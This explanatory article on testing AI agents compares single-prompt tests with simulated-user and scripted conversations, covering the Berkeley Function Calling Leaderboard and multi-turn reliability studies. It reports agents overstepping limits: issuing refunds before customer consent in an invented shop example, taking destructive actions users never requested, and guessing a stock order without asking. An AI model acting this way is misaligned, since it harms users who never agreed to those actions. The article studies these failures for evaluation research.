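# Testing AI agents with single prompts and with simulated users

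## How single-prompt tests and simulated-user tests work

An AI agent is a language model that can use software tools as well as write text. A support agent at an online shop can look up orders and issue refunds, and a coding agent can edit files and run programs. Developers test agents before release, and outside researchers compare them on benchmarks, which are shared sets of tasks with a common scoring method. *Benchmarks as Software* (Buchanan, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) points out that the scores influence product claims and research investment.

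Much of this testing uses either a single prompt or a simulated user. A single-step test gives the model one complete request and grades the response. A simulated-user test runs a whole conversation, called an episode, in which a second language model plays the customer or developer, following instructions that the tested agent cannot see. Single-step tests are cheap to run and easy to interpret, but the agent cannot ask anyone questions. A simulated user can answer questions, leave out information or change what it asks for, so two runs of the same task rarely produce the same conversation.

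### Agents, steps and turns

An agent acts through tool calls. The model writes the name of a function and the values to pass to it, such as an order number, and ordinary software runs the function and returns the result. The scaffold is the code that gives the model its instructions and tools and runs this loop. *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a January 2026 guide from Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, treats the model and its scaffold as a single unit to test.

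A grader is the code, model or person that decides whether the agent succeeded. Code is fast and consistent, but it can reject a valid answer in an unexpected form. A grading model can handle open-ended answers, but its verdicts vary and need to be checked against human ones. People are slow and expensive. For agents that change records, testers often compare the final database with the one the task should have produced. This state check can catch an agent that writes that it has booked a flight when no reservation exists. Graders and scaffolds can also change a score a lot. Anthropic reports that its model Opus 4.5 first scored 42% on CORE-Bench, where one grader rejected "96.12" because the reference answer was "96.124991…". After repairs to the test and a switch to a less restrictive scaffold, the same model scored 95%.

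A step is one output of the model, either a message or a tool call. A turn is one user message together with everything the agent does before the next user message. *Toward Scalable Verifiable Reward* (2026) uses *T* for the number of turns in a conversation and *K*ₜ for the number of tool calls the agent makes in turn *t* before it replies. If every turn ends in one message, the total number of steps is the sum of *K*ₜ + 1 over all *T* turns. An agent can therefore chat for twenty turns without calling a tool, or work for hours in response to a single user message.

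In coding tests, a single prompt can lead to thousands of steps. *SWE-Marathon* (Desai, Hu and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark in which the agent receives one instruction and then works alone for up to ten hours, on jobs such as writing a C compiler. The median is 2,347 steps, compared with the median of 187 that the paper lists for SWE-bench, a widely used set of real bug reports. Such counts are hard to compare across papers. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (2026) gives an average of only 28 steps for the SWE-bench runs it examines, perhaps because the agents differ or because the papers count steps differently.

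Everyday use of AI agents involves several turns and many steps. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) covers about 400,000 sessions with Claude Code, the company's coding agent. A typical session had about four turns, and each prompt led to around ten actions on average, sometimes more than 100. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports a median turn length of about 45 seconds, with the longest 0.1% of turns lasting more than 45 minutes.

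The word "turn" has conflicting definitions, so a "multi-turn" benchmark may not include a user. Anthropic's testing guide applies the word to an agent's successive tool calls. *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?* (2026) defines a turn as one exchange between the agent and its software environment. *User-Oriented Multi-Turn Dialogue Generation with Tool Use at scale* (2026) counts every user message, agent message and tool result as a turn. *ClawMark* (2026) defines a turn as one simulated working day.

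### From one prompt to a real person

Test formats differ mainly in how much of the exchange the tester fixes in advance.

| Format | Fixed between runs | Free to vary |
|---|---|---|
| One prompt, one response | The entire input | The response |
| One prompt, then autonomous work | The instruction, the starting files or database, the time limit | Every step, and the tool results that follow from it |
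| Fixed conversation history, last reply graded | All earlier messages on both sides | The last reply |
| Scripted user messages | Every user message and the order of the messages | Everything the agent does in between |
| Simulated user who reacts | The hidden instructions, the starting database, the choice of user model | The user's later messages and all the agent's steps |
| Real person | The starting system and, in a study, the person's assignment | The whole conversation |

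These choices affect a test's reproducibility and validity. Reproducibility is how closely a repeat of the test matches the original scores and ranking of agents. Validity is how well a score supports a claim based on it, such as that the agent will serve real customers well. A test can be reproducible without being valid. Buchanan and colleagues audited Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of 89 command-line tasks, and found faults in 28 of them. In one task, the grading code required the agent to leave a database file unchanged to the last byte, a condition missing from the instructions. An agent that followed the instructions and altered the file would fail on every repeat, so its consistent score would be poor evidence of its skill with databases.

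A fixed history makes replies easy to compare, because every agent faces the same situation. *CirrusBench* (2026), a test of cloud-service support, gives the agent the conversation so far and the customer's current query at each checkpoint. The grader then compares the agent's reply and tool call with a reference answer. But because the history contains someone else's decisions, the agent never has to deal with the consequences of its own.

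Scripted messages let the agent's mistakes accumulate, but the script cannot respond to them. If the agent asks a question the script doesn't cover, the next scripted message is sent anyway. Scripts can be useful in tests of function calling (another name for tool use). *The Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL)* (Patil, Mao and colleagues, 2025) describes a benchmark for function calling.

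A simulated user can answer questions the tester didn't foresee, but it adds a second source of variation, since the user model and the agent both choose their words partly at random. The tester can restore the starting conditions exactly but not the conversation, so these tests lack the full reproducibility that Anthropic's guide lists among the advantages of automated tests. Some designs reduce the variation by fixing parts of the conversation in advance. For a test of coding agents, *UserSWE* (Wu, Luo and colleagues, 2026) fixes the opening request, the facts that the simulated developer may reveal and the manner of speaking at each turn. The user model still picks which fact to raise and how to phrase it.

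Testers have the least control when the users are real people. *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (Laban and Hayashi, 2025) describes conversations with real users as the most natural, but harder to scale and reproduce.

Dialogue researchers simulated users long before they had large language models, because they were building telephone services for tasks such as booking flights and needed more conversations than they could record. *Quantitative Evaluation of User Simulation Techniques for Spoken Dialogue Systems* (2005) traces the statistical approach to a 1997 proposal by Eckert, Levin and Pieraccini. Their simulated caller chose each action based only on the system's last action, so its actions could be inconsistent with its goal. Other simulators followed handwritten rules and always responded identically in the same situation. Using 697 recorded dialogues, the 2005 paper found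 that no available technique reproduced the variety of real callers. *Agenda-Based User Simulation for Bootstrapping a POMDP Dialogue System* (2007) gave the simulated user a goal, such as getting the phone number of a central bar that serves beer, and an agenda, which was a stack of things still to say. A question from the system pushed a new item onto the stack, and the user's next act came off the top. The researchers set the simulator's probabilities by hand, trained a dialogue system against it, and then tested the system with 40 people. The system recommended a correct venue in 145 of 160 dialogues. *User Simulation for Evaluating Information Access Systems* (2023) objects to the common label "rule-based" for this method, because its framework is probabilistic. Building an agenda-based simulator still meant writing many rules, which *How to Build User Simulators to Train RL-based Dialog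 Systems* (2019) describes as laborious and error-prone, but researchers didn't have to annotate thousands of dialogues. *A User Simulator for Task-Completion Dialogues* (2016) kept the agenda for deciding what the user would say and used a neural network to put it into words. UserSWE divides the work in a similar way.

### One refund request, tested twice

In an invented example, Dana Ortiz bought a lamp for $52 and a kettle for $38 from a shop in one order, which arrived twelve days ago. She has opened the lamp's box and wants to return it. The shop accepts opened items within thirty days and offers either a card refund minus 10% or store credit for the full price. Its agent must check the customer's identity, state the amount and wait for the customer to agree before issuing the refund or credit.

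In the single-step test, one prompt contains all of this and also states that Dana has proved her identity, chosen store credit and told the agent to go ahead. The correct response is one call to the refund tool with four values: the order number, the lamp, $52.00 and store credit. A few lines of code can compare the agent's call with the expected one. An answer of $46.80 would mean the agent had applied the card deduction to store credit. The tester can then reword the policy, run the prompt again and see whether the error disappears.

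For the episode, the tester moves Dana's side of the story into hidden instructions for the user model. She wants to return the lamp and keep the kettle, mentions the open box only if asked, and prefers a refund to her card unless that costs her money. Her first message says only that she would like her money back for something she bought. The agent asks for her email address and the item. Dana gives the address, names the lamp and adds that she is keeping the kettle. The agent makes two tool calls, to find her account and read the order, then asks whether she has opened the box. She says she has and asks when another parcel will arrive. The agent looks up the parcel, gives her the date and quotes both refund options. Dana chooses store credit, the agent issues it and confirms, and the user model ends the conversation. The agent has taken eight steps in four turns. A state check then tests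 for one refund of $52.00 in store credit for the lamp and no change to the kettle.

In the episode, the agent can make mistakes that the complete prompt had ruled out. It might not ask whether Dana opened the box, and so promise her the full price on her card. It might refund $46.80 to her card as soon as she says she opened the box, before she has heard about the deduction or agreed to it. Or the digression about the parcel might lead it to refund the whole order, even though she said two turns earlier that she was keeping the kettle. A fixed-history test could catch any one of these mistakes by stopping the conversation just before it could happen, but the tester would have to know in advance where to stop.

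Consent is hard to grade even in an episode. If the agent issues $52.00 in store credit without asking, and Dana would have chosen store credit anyway, the final database is correct even though the agent broke the shop's rule. Yao, Shinn and colleagues acknowledge this gap in *τ-bench* (2025), a customer-service benchmark that mainly checks the final database. Anthropic's guide outlines a refund test with more graders: a state check, required calls for identity, refund and confirmation, a ten-turn limit, and a model that judges empathy, clarity and use of the policy. None of these checks establishes that the customer agreed before the agent issued the refund. The guide also advises testers to grade what an agent produced instead of the path it took. That is sensible for most tasks, but consent depends on the order of events, so a tester who wants to check it has to inspect the transcript.

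The cause of a failure is harder to find in the episode than in the single-prompt test. If the database shows a $46.80 refund to Dana's card, the agent may have misread the policy or never offered store credit. Alternatively, the user model may have strayed from its instructions and accepted the card refund, in which case the agent did nothing wrong.

### Why test suites contain both

The most obvious reason is that single-prompt tests take less computation. The single-step version of Dana's request takes one model call. The episode takes eight calls by the agent and five by the user model, including the one that ends the conversation, and each later call has to process a longer history. Running the episode five times to average out chance takes 65 calls. Long autonomous tasks take even more computation. Attempts at SWE-Marathon's tasks use an average of 27.2 million tokens, the word fragments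 that models read and write.

Because single-prompt tests need few resources, they can also cover more cases. Patil and colleagues describe a way to check function calls that can scale to thousands of functions, whereas UserSWE has 72 tasks and SWE-Marathon has 20. The shop could write a separate prompt for every clause of its returns policy, including a request to return an item on day 31, which the agent should refuse. Anthropic recommends testing both cases where the agent should take an action and cases where it shouldn't, because a suite that only rewards the action encourages agents to overuse it. It says 20 to 50 simple tasks drawn from real failures are enough to start with.

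Comparing results from the two formats can help locate a fault. In an episode, an early error affects everything that depends on it, so the final score does not show where the trouble began. If the shop's episode scores fall after an update while its single-step scores hold steady, the refund call itself is probably sound, and the team can start by checking what the agent asked, what it remembered and when it acted during the conversation. If both scores fall, that suggests a more basic problem.

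The main argument for running episodes with simulated users is that they resemble real use. Laban and Hayashi note from studies of conversation logs that real requests often leave out information the task needs. Anthropic reports that when Claude Code stopped work on its own, it did so to offer a choice between approaches in 35% of cases, to clarify a vague request in 13% and to seek approval in 11%. These figures come from one coding product, and Claude itself classified the stops, but none of these behaviours is useful in a test where the prompt specifies everything and nobody can reply.

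The format can also change which agent looks best. Wu and colleagues ran eleven coding agents on 72 tasks, with up to eight turns per task. Claude Fable 5.1 solved the most tasks within one turn (23, or 31.9%), while GPT-6-Astra had solved the most by the eighth (59, or 81.9%). With only 72 tasks, a narrow lead could rest on a handful of them. The one-turn score also can't stand in for an ordinary single-prompt score, because the simulated developer's opening message leaves out information that a complete bug report would include.

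## The Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard: single calls and scripted conversations

The Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL) scores each model on both single prompts and conversations with a scripted user. A team at the University of California, Berkeley, runs it. Its creators, Patil and colleagues, describe it as the de facto standard for testing function calls.

### From single calls to agentic tasks

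The team first needed the benchmark for its own models. In 2022 it could not find an open model that called functions reliably without examples, so it trained one, but then had no good way to measure how well any model called functions. The team gives this account in Salesforce's announcement of an audio version of the benchmark. The project's release notes, copied in G-REPA's *Gorilla* repository, give the date of each version.

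Version 1 appeared on 26 February 2024 and contained single-turn prompts chosen by the benchmark's creators. *STAR* (2026) notes that this first set may be vulnerable to contamination, in which public test items end up in a model's training data. Version 2, released on 20 August 2024, added "live" functions and requests from companies and individual users, partly to counter contamination and partly to reduce the bias of a set chosen by a few people.

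Version 3 followed on 21 September 2024. It added conversations with several user turns and tasks that need a sequence of calls, because single calls could not test how a model handles a longer workflow or a service whose records change during the task. *LoopTool* (2025) counts 3,951 single-turn and 1,000 multi-turn cases in that version. Version 4, dated 17 July 2025, moved on to what the team calls agentic tasks, which cover searching the web, storing and retrieving memories, and coping with changes in format. According to the notes, the team made this change because agents are built on function calling.

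### How the grader checks a single call

BFCL grades most single-turn items without running the function. The grader parses the model's output into an abstract syntax tree, which separates the function's name from the names and values of its parameters. It then compares the tree with an answer key, which may accept several values for one parameter. According to *Behavior Knowledge Merge in Reinforced Agentic Models* (2026), the method tolerates differences in formatting and argument order but is strict about data types.

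The Gorilla documentation includes a weather function that can serve as an example. It takes a location, which must be text, and a unit, which must be "celsius" or "fahrenheit". Suppose a user asks for the temperature in San Francisco in Celsius:

- `get_current_weather(location="San Francisco", unit="celsius")` is correct, and would still be correct with the two arguments swapped.
- `get_current_weather(location="San Francisco", unit="fahrenheit")` fails. The call would run and return a real temperature, but not the one the user asked for.
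- `get_current_weather(location=94103, unit="celsius")` fails because the location is a number.

For some BFCL items, the right answer is to call no function. One such item, in a copy on Hugging Face, asks for the area of a triangle with a base of 10 metres and a height of 5 metres, but the only function available calculates body mass index. The answer key is an empty list, so a model passes if it replies "25 square metres" and fails if it calls the function with a weight of 10 and a height of 5.

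A model that can't produce a valid call will pass these "irrelevance" items. A high irrelevance score therefore means little unless the model also does well on items that require a call.

### Conversations written in advance

The multi-turn part of version 4 has 200 scenarios in each of four variants, or 800 conversations. *CAREFUL-Bench* (Kovalenko and Redchych, 2026) describes the eight simulated services used in these conversations, which include a file system, a trading account and a travel-booking service and offer 128 functions in total. Each scenario includes all the user's messages and, for each turn, a list of reference calls that would do what the user wants. In the base variant, a conversation averages 3.7 turns and 5.7 reference calls.

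The software sends the first user message and lets the agent work until it takes a step without a function call. Then it sends the next message, whatever the agent has just written. To grade a turn, it runs the agent's calls on one copy of the services and the reference calls on another. The turn passes if both of these conditions hold:

- The visible state of the two copies is the same.
- Every result returned by the reference calls also appears among the results the agent has obtained so far, in any order.

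Lookups don't change the state, so without the second check an agent could skip a request for a share price and still pass. A turn also fails if the reference includes a call and the agent makes none, and one failed turn fails the whole conversation.

Extra calls don't lower the score as long as both conditions still hold, so an agent can delete a file, recreate it and still pass. Kovalenko and Redchych replayed saved runs under a stricter rule that failed any conversation in which the agent repeated certain changes or took a destructive action the user hadn't requested, such as deleting data, messaging someone or spending money. Llama-xLAM-2-8B, a small open model built for function calling, fell from 70.1% to 53.6% on average across the four variants. Claude Sonnet 5.5 fell only from 64.9% to 59.1% and moved ahead.

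In the base variant, the agent has everything it needs. The long-context variant adds much more material. In the missing-function variant, the software withholds a necessary function for one turn. In the missing-parameter variant, a user message omits a necessary value. For example, a user asks the agent to buy 100 shares at $150 without naming the company. The agent should ask which company, and the next scripted message gives the answer, Apple.

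### How the weights affect the ranking

*ImproveAnyTask* (2026) gives the weights that version 4 uses for its overall score.

| Group | Weight |
|---|---|
| Single calls written or chosen by the benchmark's creators ("non-live") | 10% |
| Single calls contributed by users ("live") | 10% |
| Irrelevance: no function on offer fits | 10% |
| Multi-turn conversations | 30% |
| Web search | 20% |
| Memory | 20% |

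The format sensitivity test has no weight in the overall score. Single-turn prompts and scripted conversations each make up 30% of it, although the prompts far outnumber the conversations. *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026) counts 4,441 test cases outside web search and memory, of which only 800 are conversations.

The weighting can change which model ranks higher. Suppose model A scores 92 in each of the three single-turn groups and 40 in conversations, while model B scores 76 in each group and 66 in conversations. Both score 50 on web search and memory. Under the official weights, A gets 0.3 × 92 + 0.3 × 40 + 0.4 × 50 = 59.6 and B gets 62.6. If web search and memory are left out and every remaining test case counts equally, single-turn prompts make up 82% of the total, and A leads by 82.6 to 74.2.

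Skipping a group can also move a model down the leaderboard. According to the maintainers' instructions on PyPI's *Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL)* page, summary scores count any category that has not been run as zero. A's overall score would drop to 49.6 if its developers skipped web search. *ImproveAnyTask* avoids this by removing web search and rescaling the other weights, but warns that the result is not comparable with an official score.

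Real models can also be much better at single calls than at conversations. In 2025 Patil and colleagues found that the best models excelled at single calls but had trouble with memory and long tasks. *Agent-Reflex* (2026) notes that a model can be close to perfect on non-live calls while failing the multi-turn categories. In Kovalenko and Redchych's runs, the small open model Qwen3-4B-2507 averaged only 21.9% across the four multi-turn variants. Scores in conversations are low partly because a conversation needs several correct calls in a row. But if a model had a 95% chance of getting each call right, independently of the others, it would complete about 75% of conversations with 5.7 calls. A model that handles single calls that well but falls far short of 75% probably has another weakness, such as trouble choosing the next call from earlier results or knowing when the user's request is finished.

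The overall score can also hide a large drop on single calls. If further training lowered a model's non-live score by 50 points, the overall score would fall by only 5, and a 17-point gain in conversations would more than offset this.

### What a script gains and loses

Because the user's messages are fixed, every agent receives the same ones, whereas a simulated user might give one agent an extra hint or fail to follow its instructions with another. The test is also cheap, since only the agent needs a language model. Kovalenko and Redchych ran all 800 conversations with Claude Haiku 5.5 for $2.75. The grader is ordinary code, so they could apply new rules to saved runs without calling the models again.

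The scores still vary. Two runs of the same open model, under conditions that turned out to make no difference, had different pass/fail results on 22 to 147 of the 800 conversations.

The main drawback of a scripted conversation is that the user can't react to the agent. In the Dana's lamp example, the shop's agent had to state the refund and wait for her to agree. A BFCL agent that did this would make no call in that turn, and would fail if the reference included one. Kovalenko and Redchych found that 322 of the 734 reference turns in the base variant include a destructive action, none with a request for confirmation first. Skipping confirmation is sometimes reasonable, since a user who says "cancel the order" has arguably agreed already, but an agent can't get credit for being more careful.

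A script can also stop matching the conversation. In the share-buying scenario, Qwen3.6-27B guessed that the user meant Apple and placed the correct order. When the next scripted message named Apple, the model made no call because it had already placed the order. The guess was unjustified, but the model failed because it ordered a turn early. Liu and Han (2026), in *Asking Earns Nothing*, use this case to show how closely an agent has to follow the expected sequence.

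Kovalenko and Redchych tried a compromise, a scripted user who can give a few fixed answers. If the agent proposes a destructive action that the reference also takes, the user says yes. If it proposes only destructive actions that the reference does not take, the user says no and repeats the request. For other questions, the user normally just repeats the request. Claude Haiku 5.5's average score rose from 49.1% to 53.5%. Of the 101 conversations where the user answered at least once, Haiku passed 29, compared with 11 under the ordinary script.

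Most of the other models gained little or nothing. Three of them asked so few questions that the user gave each at most three answers. Qwen3-8B received 122 answers but often failed to act on them. Even Haiku usually asked for clarification, not permission, and only 3.8% of its destructive calls followed a yes from the user. The silent script therefore lowers some models' scores by a few points, but it doesn't explain most of their failures.

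### The turn that the grader skips

The missing-function and missing-parameter variants are meant to test whether an agent asks for what it needs. But when Liu and Han read the grading code, they found that it skips the turn where the agent should ask, because the list of reference calls for that turn is empty. An agent therefore gets no credit for asking and loses none for guessing, unless the guess causes trouble later. An agent that asks a second question on the next turn fails for making no call. *Silent Instrument Errors Reorder Agent Leaderboards* (Liu, 2026) cites this audit alongside grading faults on other leaderboards.

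Liu and Han tested the agents' decisions using material already in the benchmark. Each incomplete request has a complete version at the same point in the base variant. They selected 223 pairs in which the complete request requires a change to the simulated world, such as placing an order. The agent should attempt a change when the request is complete but not when it is incomplete. Decision accuracy is the average of the success rates for the two cases, so an agent that always acts or never acts scores 50%.

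| Model | Official score on the incomplete items | Acts when complete | Holds back when incomplete | Decision accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5.4 | 32.7% | 83.4% | 78.0% | 80.7% |
| gemma-4-31B-it | 50.7% | 97.8% | 59.2% | 78.5% |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 47.1% | 89.7% | 66.8% | 78.3% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 52.5% | 91.5% | 63.2% | 77.4% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 58.7% | 97.8% | 56.5% | 77.1% |
| deepseek-v4-flash | 52.0% | 92.4% | 59.2% | 75.8% |
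| gemma-4-E4B-it | 22.9% | 83.4% | 52.0% | 67.7% |

The official score put gpt-5.4 sixth out of seven, although it had the best decision accuracy. Its lead in accuracy is uncertain, because its 95% interval runs from 77.3% to 84.1% and the next five models are within three points of one another. The contrast with the official ranking is much larger than that uncertainty. Still, in many of its failed conversations, gpt-5.4 asked the right question, received the answer and then did nothing on a later turn, which a real customer would also count as a failure. The official score measures how well a model carries out the other turns, but it is a poor measure of whether the model knows when to ask.

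An experiment with the instructions supports this reading. Liu and Han told gpt-5.4 to carry out tasks immediately, without asking follow-up questions or refusing. Its official score rose by 16.0 points in the missing-function variant and 13.5 in the missing-parameter variant. Its decision accuracy barely changed, because it acted more often on both complete and incomplete requests. In the missing-parameter variant, it attempted a change on 22.8% of the incomplete turns, up from 11.4%. They then told gemma-4-31B-it to ask before guessing. Its decision accuracy rose by 4.5 points, while its official score rose by 0.5 points in the missing-parameter variant and fell by 5.0 in the missing-function variant. A developer who tunes a model to raise the official score therefore has little reason to teach it to ask, though Liu and Han tried each instruction on only one model, and others may respond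 differently.

BFCL's maintainers added a check on the skipped turn on 31 October 2024, requiring the model to make no call, but removed it on 8 November. Huanzhi Mao, one of the benchmark's creators, explained that the test would instead check whether the model performs correctly once it has the missing information. The change had some merit because a rule against all calls would probably have failed agents that looked something up before asking. Qwen3.8-Max did so on 132 of the 149 incomplete turns where it held back. But the maintainers could have allowed lookups and still penalised guesses, as Liu and Han's measure does. By 8 September 2026, nobody had opened an issue or proposed a change in the project's repository to give credit for asking on that turn. The maintainers have made no known public reply to the audit.

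## The same task given at once or in pieces

BFCL's single calls and its conversations are different tasks, so a lower score in conversations may only mean that those tasks are harder. In an experiment reported in May 2025, Laban and Hayashi avoided this problem by giving models the same tasks in both forms. They took 600 instructions from existing single-prompt benchmarks, split each into pieces, and had a simulated user send the pieces one message at a time. They tested 15 models, running each instruction ten times per model in each of three conditions. They simulated more than 200,000 conversations in total, at a cost of about $5,000.

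### A snowball problem in five pieces

One of the instructions comes from GSM8K, a collection of school arithmetic problems. Jay makes 20 snowballs an hour, but 2 melt every 15 minutes, and the question is how long he will take to have 60. Eight melt each hour, so he gains 12 and needs 5 hours.

The researchers split this problem into five pieces, which they call shards. The first asks only how long it will be before Jay is ready for a snowball fight. The others add that the fight is with his sister, that he makes 20 snowballs an hour, that he wants 60, and that 2 melt every 15 minutes. Each model then faced the problem in three conditions:

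- **Full:** one message contains the original problem.
- **Concatenated:** one message lists all five pieces as bullet points.
- **Piece by piece:** the first message contains the first piece, and each later message adds at most one more. The user model, GPT-4o-mini, picks the piece that best fits the conversation and rephrases it.

In the third condition, the model can ask a question, discuss the problem or answer at any point. The conversation ends when the model answers correctly or the simulated user has no pieces left to give.

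Suppose the model learns the rate of 20 snowballs an hour and the target of 60, and answers "3 hours". The simulated user then mentions that snowballs are melting. The model should start the calculation again. If it adjusts its first answer instead, it may calculate that 24 snowballs have melted in three hours and that replacing them takes another 1.2 hours. Its new answer of 4.2 hours is still wrong, because snowballs keep melting during the extra 1.2 hours.

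The concatenated condition checks whether rewording the instructions lowers scores. Splitting an instruction means rewriting it, which could lose a fact, and the models would then also do badly when they saw all the rewritten pieces at once. Their concatenated scores averaged 95.1% of their full scores, so rewording can't explain a much larger drop. The researchers had already discarded instructions whose concatenated version scored less than 80% of the original in preliminary runs, so the result applies only to instructions that passed this filter.

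The instructions cover six tasks. GPT-4.1, one of the strongest models in the experiment, had these scores:

| Task | What the model writes | Full | Concatenated | Piece by piece | Relative drop from full to pieces |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code | A Python function | 96.6 | 88.7 | 72.6 | 25% |
| Database | A database query in SQL | 93.0 | 86.5 | 46.0 | 51% |
| Actions | Function calls, from BFCL | 94.7 | 98.5 | 62.9 | 34% |
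| Math | The answer to a word problem | 91.7 | 89.7 | 70.7 | 23% |
| Data-to-text | A caption for a table | 54.6 | 54.4 | 28.6 | 48% |
| Summary | A summary of about twenty documents, with citations | 26.5 | 26.8 | 13.3 | 50% |

The first four tasks are scored pass or fail, and the last two are scored from 0 to 100. Every model scored lower on every task it attempted when the instruction came in pieces than when it came all at once. The scores of the two reasoning models, o3 and DeepSeek-R1, dropped about as much as those of the others.

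The paper's introduction reports an overall drop of 25 points, from about 90% to 65%, while its abstract reports a drop of 39%. To get the 39%, the researchers divided each model's loss on each task by its score when given the task at once, then averaged the results. GPT-4.1 lost 21 points on math and 13 on summaries, but its summary score halved, so the summary result counts for twice as much in the average. The mean of the last column above is 38%, and the same calculation for all fifteen models gives 39%.

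The 90% and 65% are harder to trace. Even Gemini 2.5 Pro, which has the highest full scores, averages only 78% across the six tasks, so 90% can't be the average of all the scores. The 39% is safer to quote, as long as it isn't mistaken for a loss of 39 percentage points.

### Aptitude and unreliability

A lower average can mean that a model has lost the ability to do a task, or that it still can on a good run but has more bad ones. To separate the two, Laban and Hayashi calculated three figures from the scores *S*₁ to *S*ₙ of *n* runs of the same instruction, with *n* = 10, and averaged each figure over the instructions:

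- **Average performance** is (*S*₁ + … + *S*ₙ) / *n*.
- **Aptitude** is the 90th percentile of the scores, an estimate of how well the model does on a good run.
- **Unreliability** is the 90th percentile minus the 10th, the gap between a good run and a bad one.

Suppose two models each attempt ten problems ten times, and a correct answer scores 100. Model A solves six problems every time and never solves the other four, so its average and aptitude are both 60 and its unreliability is 0. Model B solves each problem in six of its ten attempts. Its average is also 60, but its aptitude and unreliability are both 100. Users can learn which problems to give model A, but they can't tell whether a given attempt by model B has succeeded.

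Aptitude fell by 16% on average when models received the instruction in pieces instead of all at once, while unreliability rose by 112%. Good and bad runs of the same instruction were about 50 points apart when it was given in pieces. The more able models were also more reliable with a single message, but all fifteen were about equally unreliable with the piece-by-piece version.

The researchers conclude that most of the damage is to reliability. For pass/fail tasks, though, the aptitude measure is generous. A model that solves a problem in three runs out of ten has the same aptitude, 100, as one that solves it in all ten, even though its average is 70 points lower. The small loss of aptitude therefore means that success usually remained possible, and says little about how often it happened. (τ-bench's pass^k is much stricter, since it requires success in all of *k* runs.)

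Temperature is the setting that controls how much chance enters a model's choice of words. When GPT-4o received the full instruction at once, lowering its temperature from 1 to 0 reduced its unreliability from 17.8 to 2.8. When the instruction came in pieces, unreliability was still 29.7 for GPT-4o and 30.5 for GPT-4o-mini, even with both the tested model and the user model at 0. Models are not perfectly deterministic even at temperature 0, and one different word in an early reply can change the rest of the conversation. A tester therefore can't make a simulated-user test reproducible just by setting both temperatures to 0.

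Repeating earlier information helped more. On the four pass/fail tasks, GPT-4o scored 93.0 when it got the full instructions at once and 59.1 when it got them in pieces. When every user message repeated all the earlier pieces, it scored 65.3. When the simulated user instead added one final message with all the pieces, it scored 76.6, recovering about half of the drop. In a real product, however, the software can't predict which message will be the last.

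### Harsher and kinder than real use

The simulated user reveals at most one piece per message, so a model that responds to the first snowball message with three sensible questions gets at most one answer. Real people often leave something out too, but few would limit themselves to one piece at a time. In an experiment by Chang, Anderson and Hofman, which Laban and Hayashi cite, annotators had to put complete questions to a model through a chat, and they conveyed the whole question 34% of the time.

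To test whether the small size of the pieces caused the problem, the researchers split 31 instructions in different ways, from two pieces up to eight. GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini became much less reliable with only two pieces, and finer splits made little further difference. This answers much of the objection that the pieces were too small, at least for these two models on these 31 instructions.

In other respects the test is easier than real use. The user's goal is clear from the first message, and every conversation that runs its full course gives the model all the necessary information. Nobody gives up in frustration, misunderstands a term or asks for something impossible. The model also gets several attempts, and a right answer counts even after three wrong ones, although a real customer might have acted on the first. The researchers think their results probably underestimate unreliability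 in real use. They may be right, but some features of the test lower the score and others raise it, and an experiment without human users can't show which matter more.

They also inspected 200 conversations from the code, database, actions and math tasks to see how often the simulation went wrong. The simulated user revealed exactly one complete piece in 96% of the messages they checked, and 98% of its messages fitted the conversation. The components that classify the model's replies and extract its answers were correct 95% and 97% of the time, respectively. Some errors did no harm because the simulated user corrected them later, and about 98% of the conversations were valid overall. Simulation errors are therefore far too rare to explain drops of 20 to 50 points. The audit shows that the simulated user followed its rules, but it does not establish that people behave the same way.

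### Reruns with models from 2026

The fifteen models date from 2024 and 2025. *What If LLMs Ate Their Words* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) repeated the comparison with five models on 627 instructions from the same six tasks. GPT-4o lost 19.3 points when the instructions came in pieces, while the newer GPT-5.6 Luna lost 13.7 and Grok 4.5 lost 16.4. DeepSeek V3.2 lost 21.1 and Qwen3-14B lost 22.4. Grok 4.5 had the highest scores when given the full instructions, but GPT-5.6 Luna lost the fewest points.

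*You Changed Your Mind, The Model Didn't* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) found a much larger gap. It adapted 414 of the original tasks, leaving out captions and summaries. Average accuracy across eight models, including Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Luna, fell from 91.7% to 55.4%. Several newer models lost little accuracy on code. GPT-5.6 Luna fell from 96% to 93%, and DeepSeek-V4-Flash from 98% to 95%.

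The two reruns give different results for the same model. GPT-5.6 Luna lost an average of 13.7 points over six tasks in the first rerun and 29.5 points over four tasks in the second. The first rerun's two extra tasks, captions and summaries, don't fully explain the difference. Even if the model had lost nothing on them, its average loss on the other four would be only about 21 points. The details of the set-up evidently affect the size of the loss, and neither rerun copies the original exactly. For example, both grade only the model's last reply, whereas the original accepted a correct answer at any point.

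Chen and colleagues' database scores are also oddly uniform. When the questions were given in pieces, five of the eight models answered 45 or 46 of the 107 correctly, and these five ranged from open models of modest size to Claude Sonnet 5. Models that differ so much would not normally get the same score, so something in the test may be limiting them all. Chen and colleagues didn't include a control that joined the pieces into a single message, which would have helped to check this. There is good evidence that current models still lose accuracy when a task is given in pieces, but the size of the loss is uncertain.

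### The effect of the model's own replies

In the original transcripts, models seem to commit to an answer too early. On code and math, Laban and Hayashi found that models averaged 30.9 when they first offered an answer in the opening fifth of the conversation, and 64.4 when they waited until the last fifth. Some of this difference may come from the kinds of problem that models answer early. Even correct Python functions were 27% longer than those written from full instructions, perhaps because models had added to an old answer instead of starting again.

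A translation experiment fits this explanation. GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini translated a ten-sentence document equally well whether they received it two sentences at a time or all at once. A new sentence leaves the earlier translations intact, whereas the melting rate changes the whole answer to the snowball problem.

Li and colleagues directly tested how the model's earlier replies affect its last one. In 2,973 finished conversations, they replaced every reply except the last with the word "Acknowledged" and had the same model write the last one again. The average score rose by only 2.7 points, from 55.0 to 57.7. Scores rose by 22.3 points on function calls but fell by 13.3 on code, perhaps because a draft program is useful even if it needs changes. On pass/fail tasks, 51% of the failed conversations passed after the edit and 15% of the successful ones failed, although some of these results would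 have changed in a rerun without the edit.

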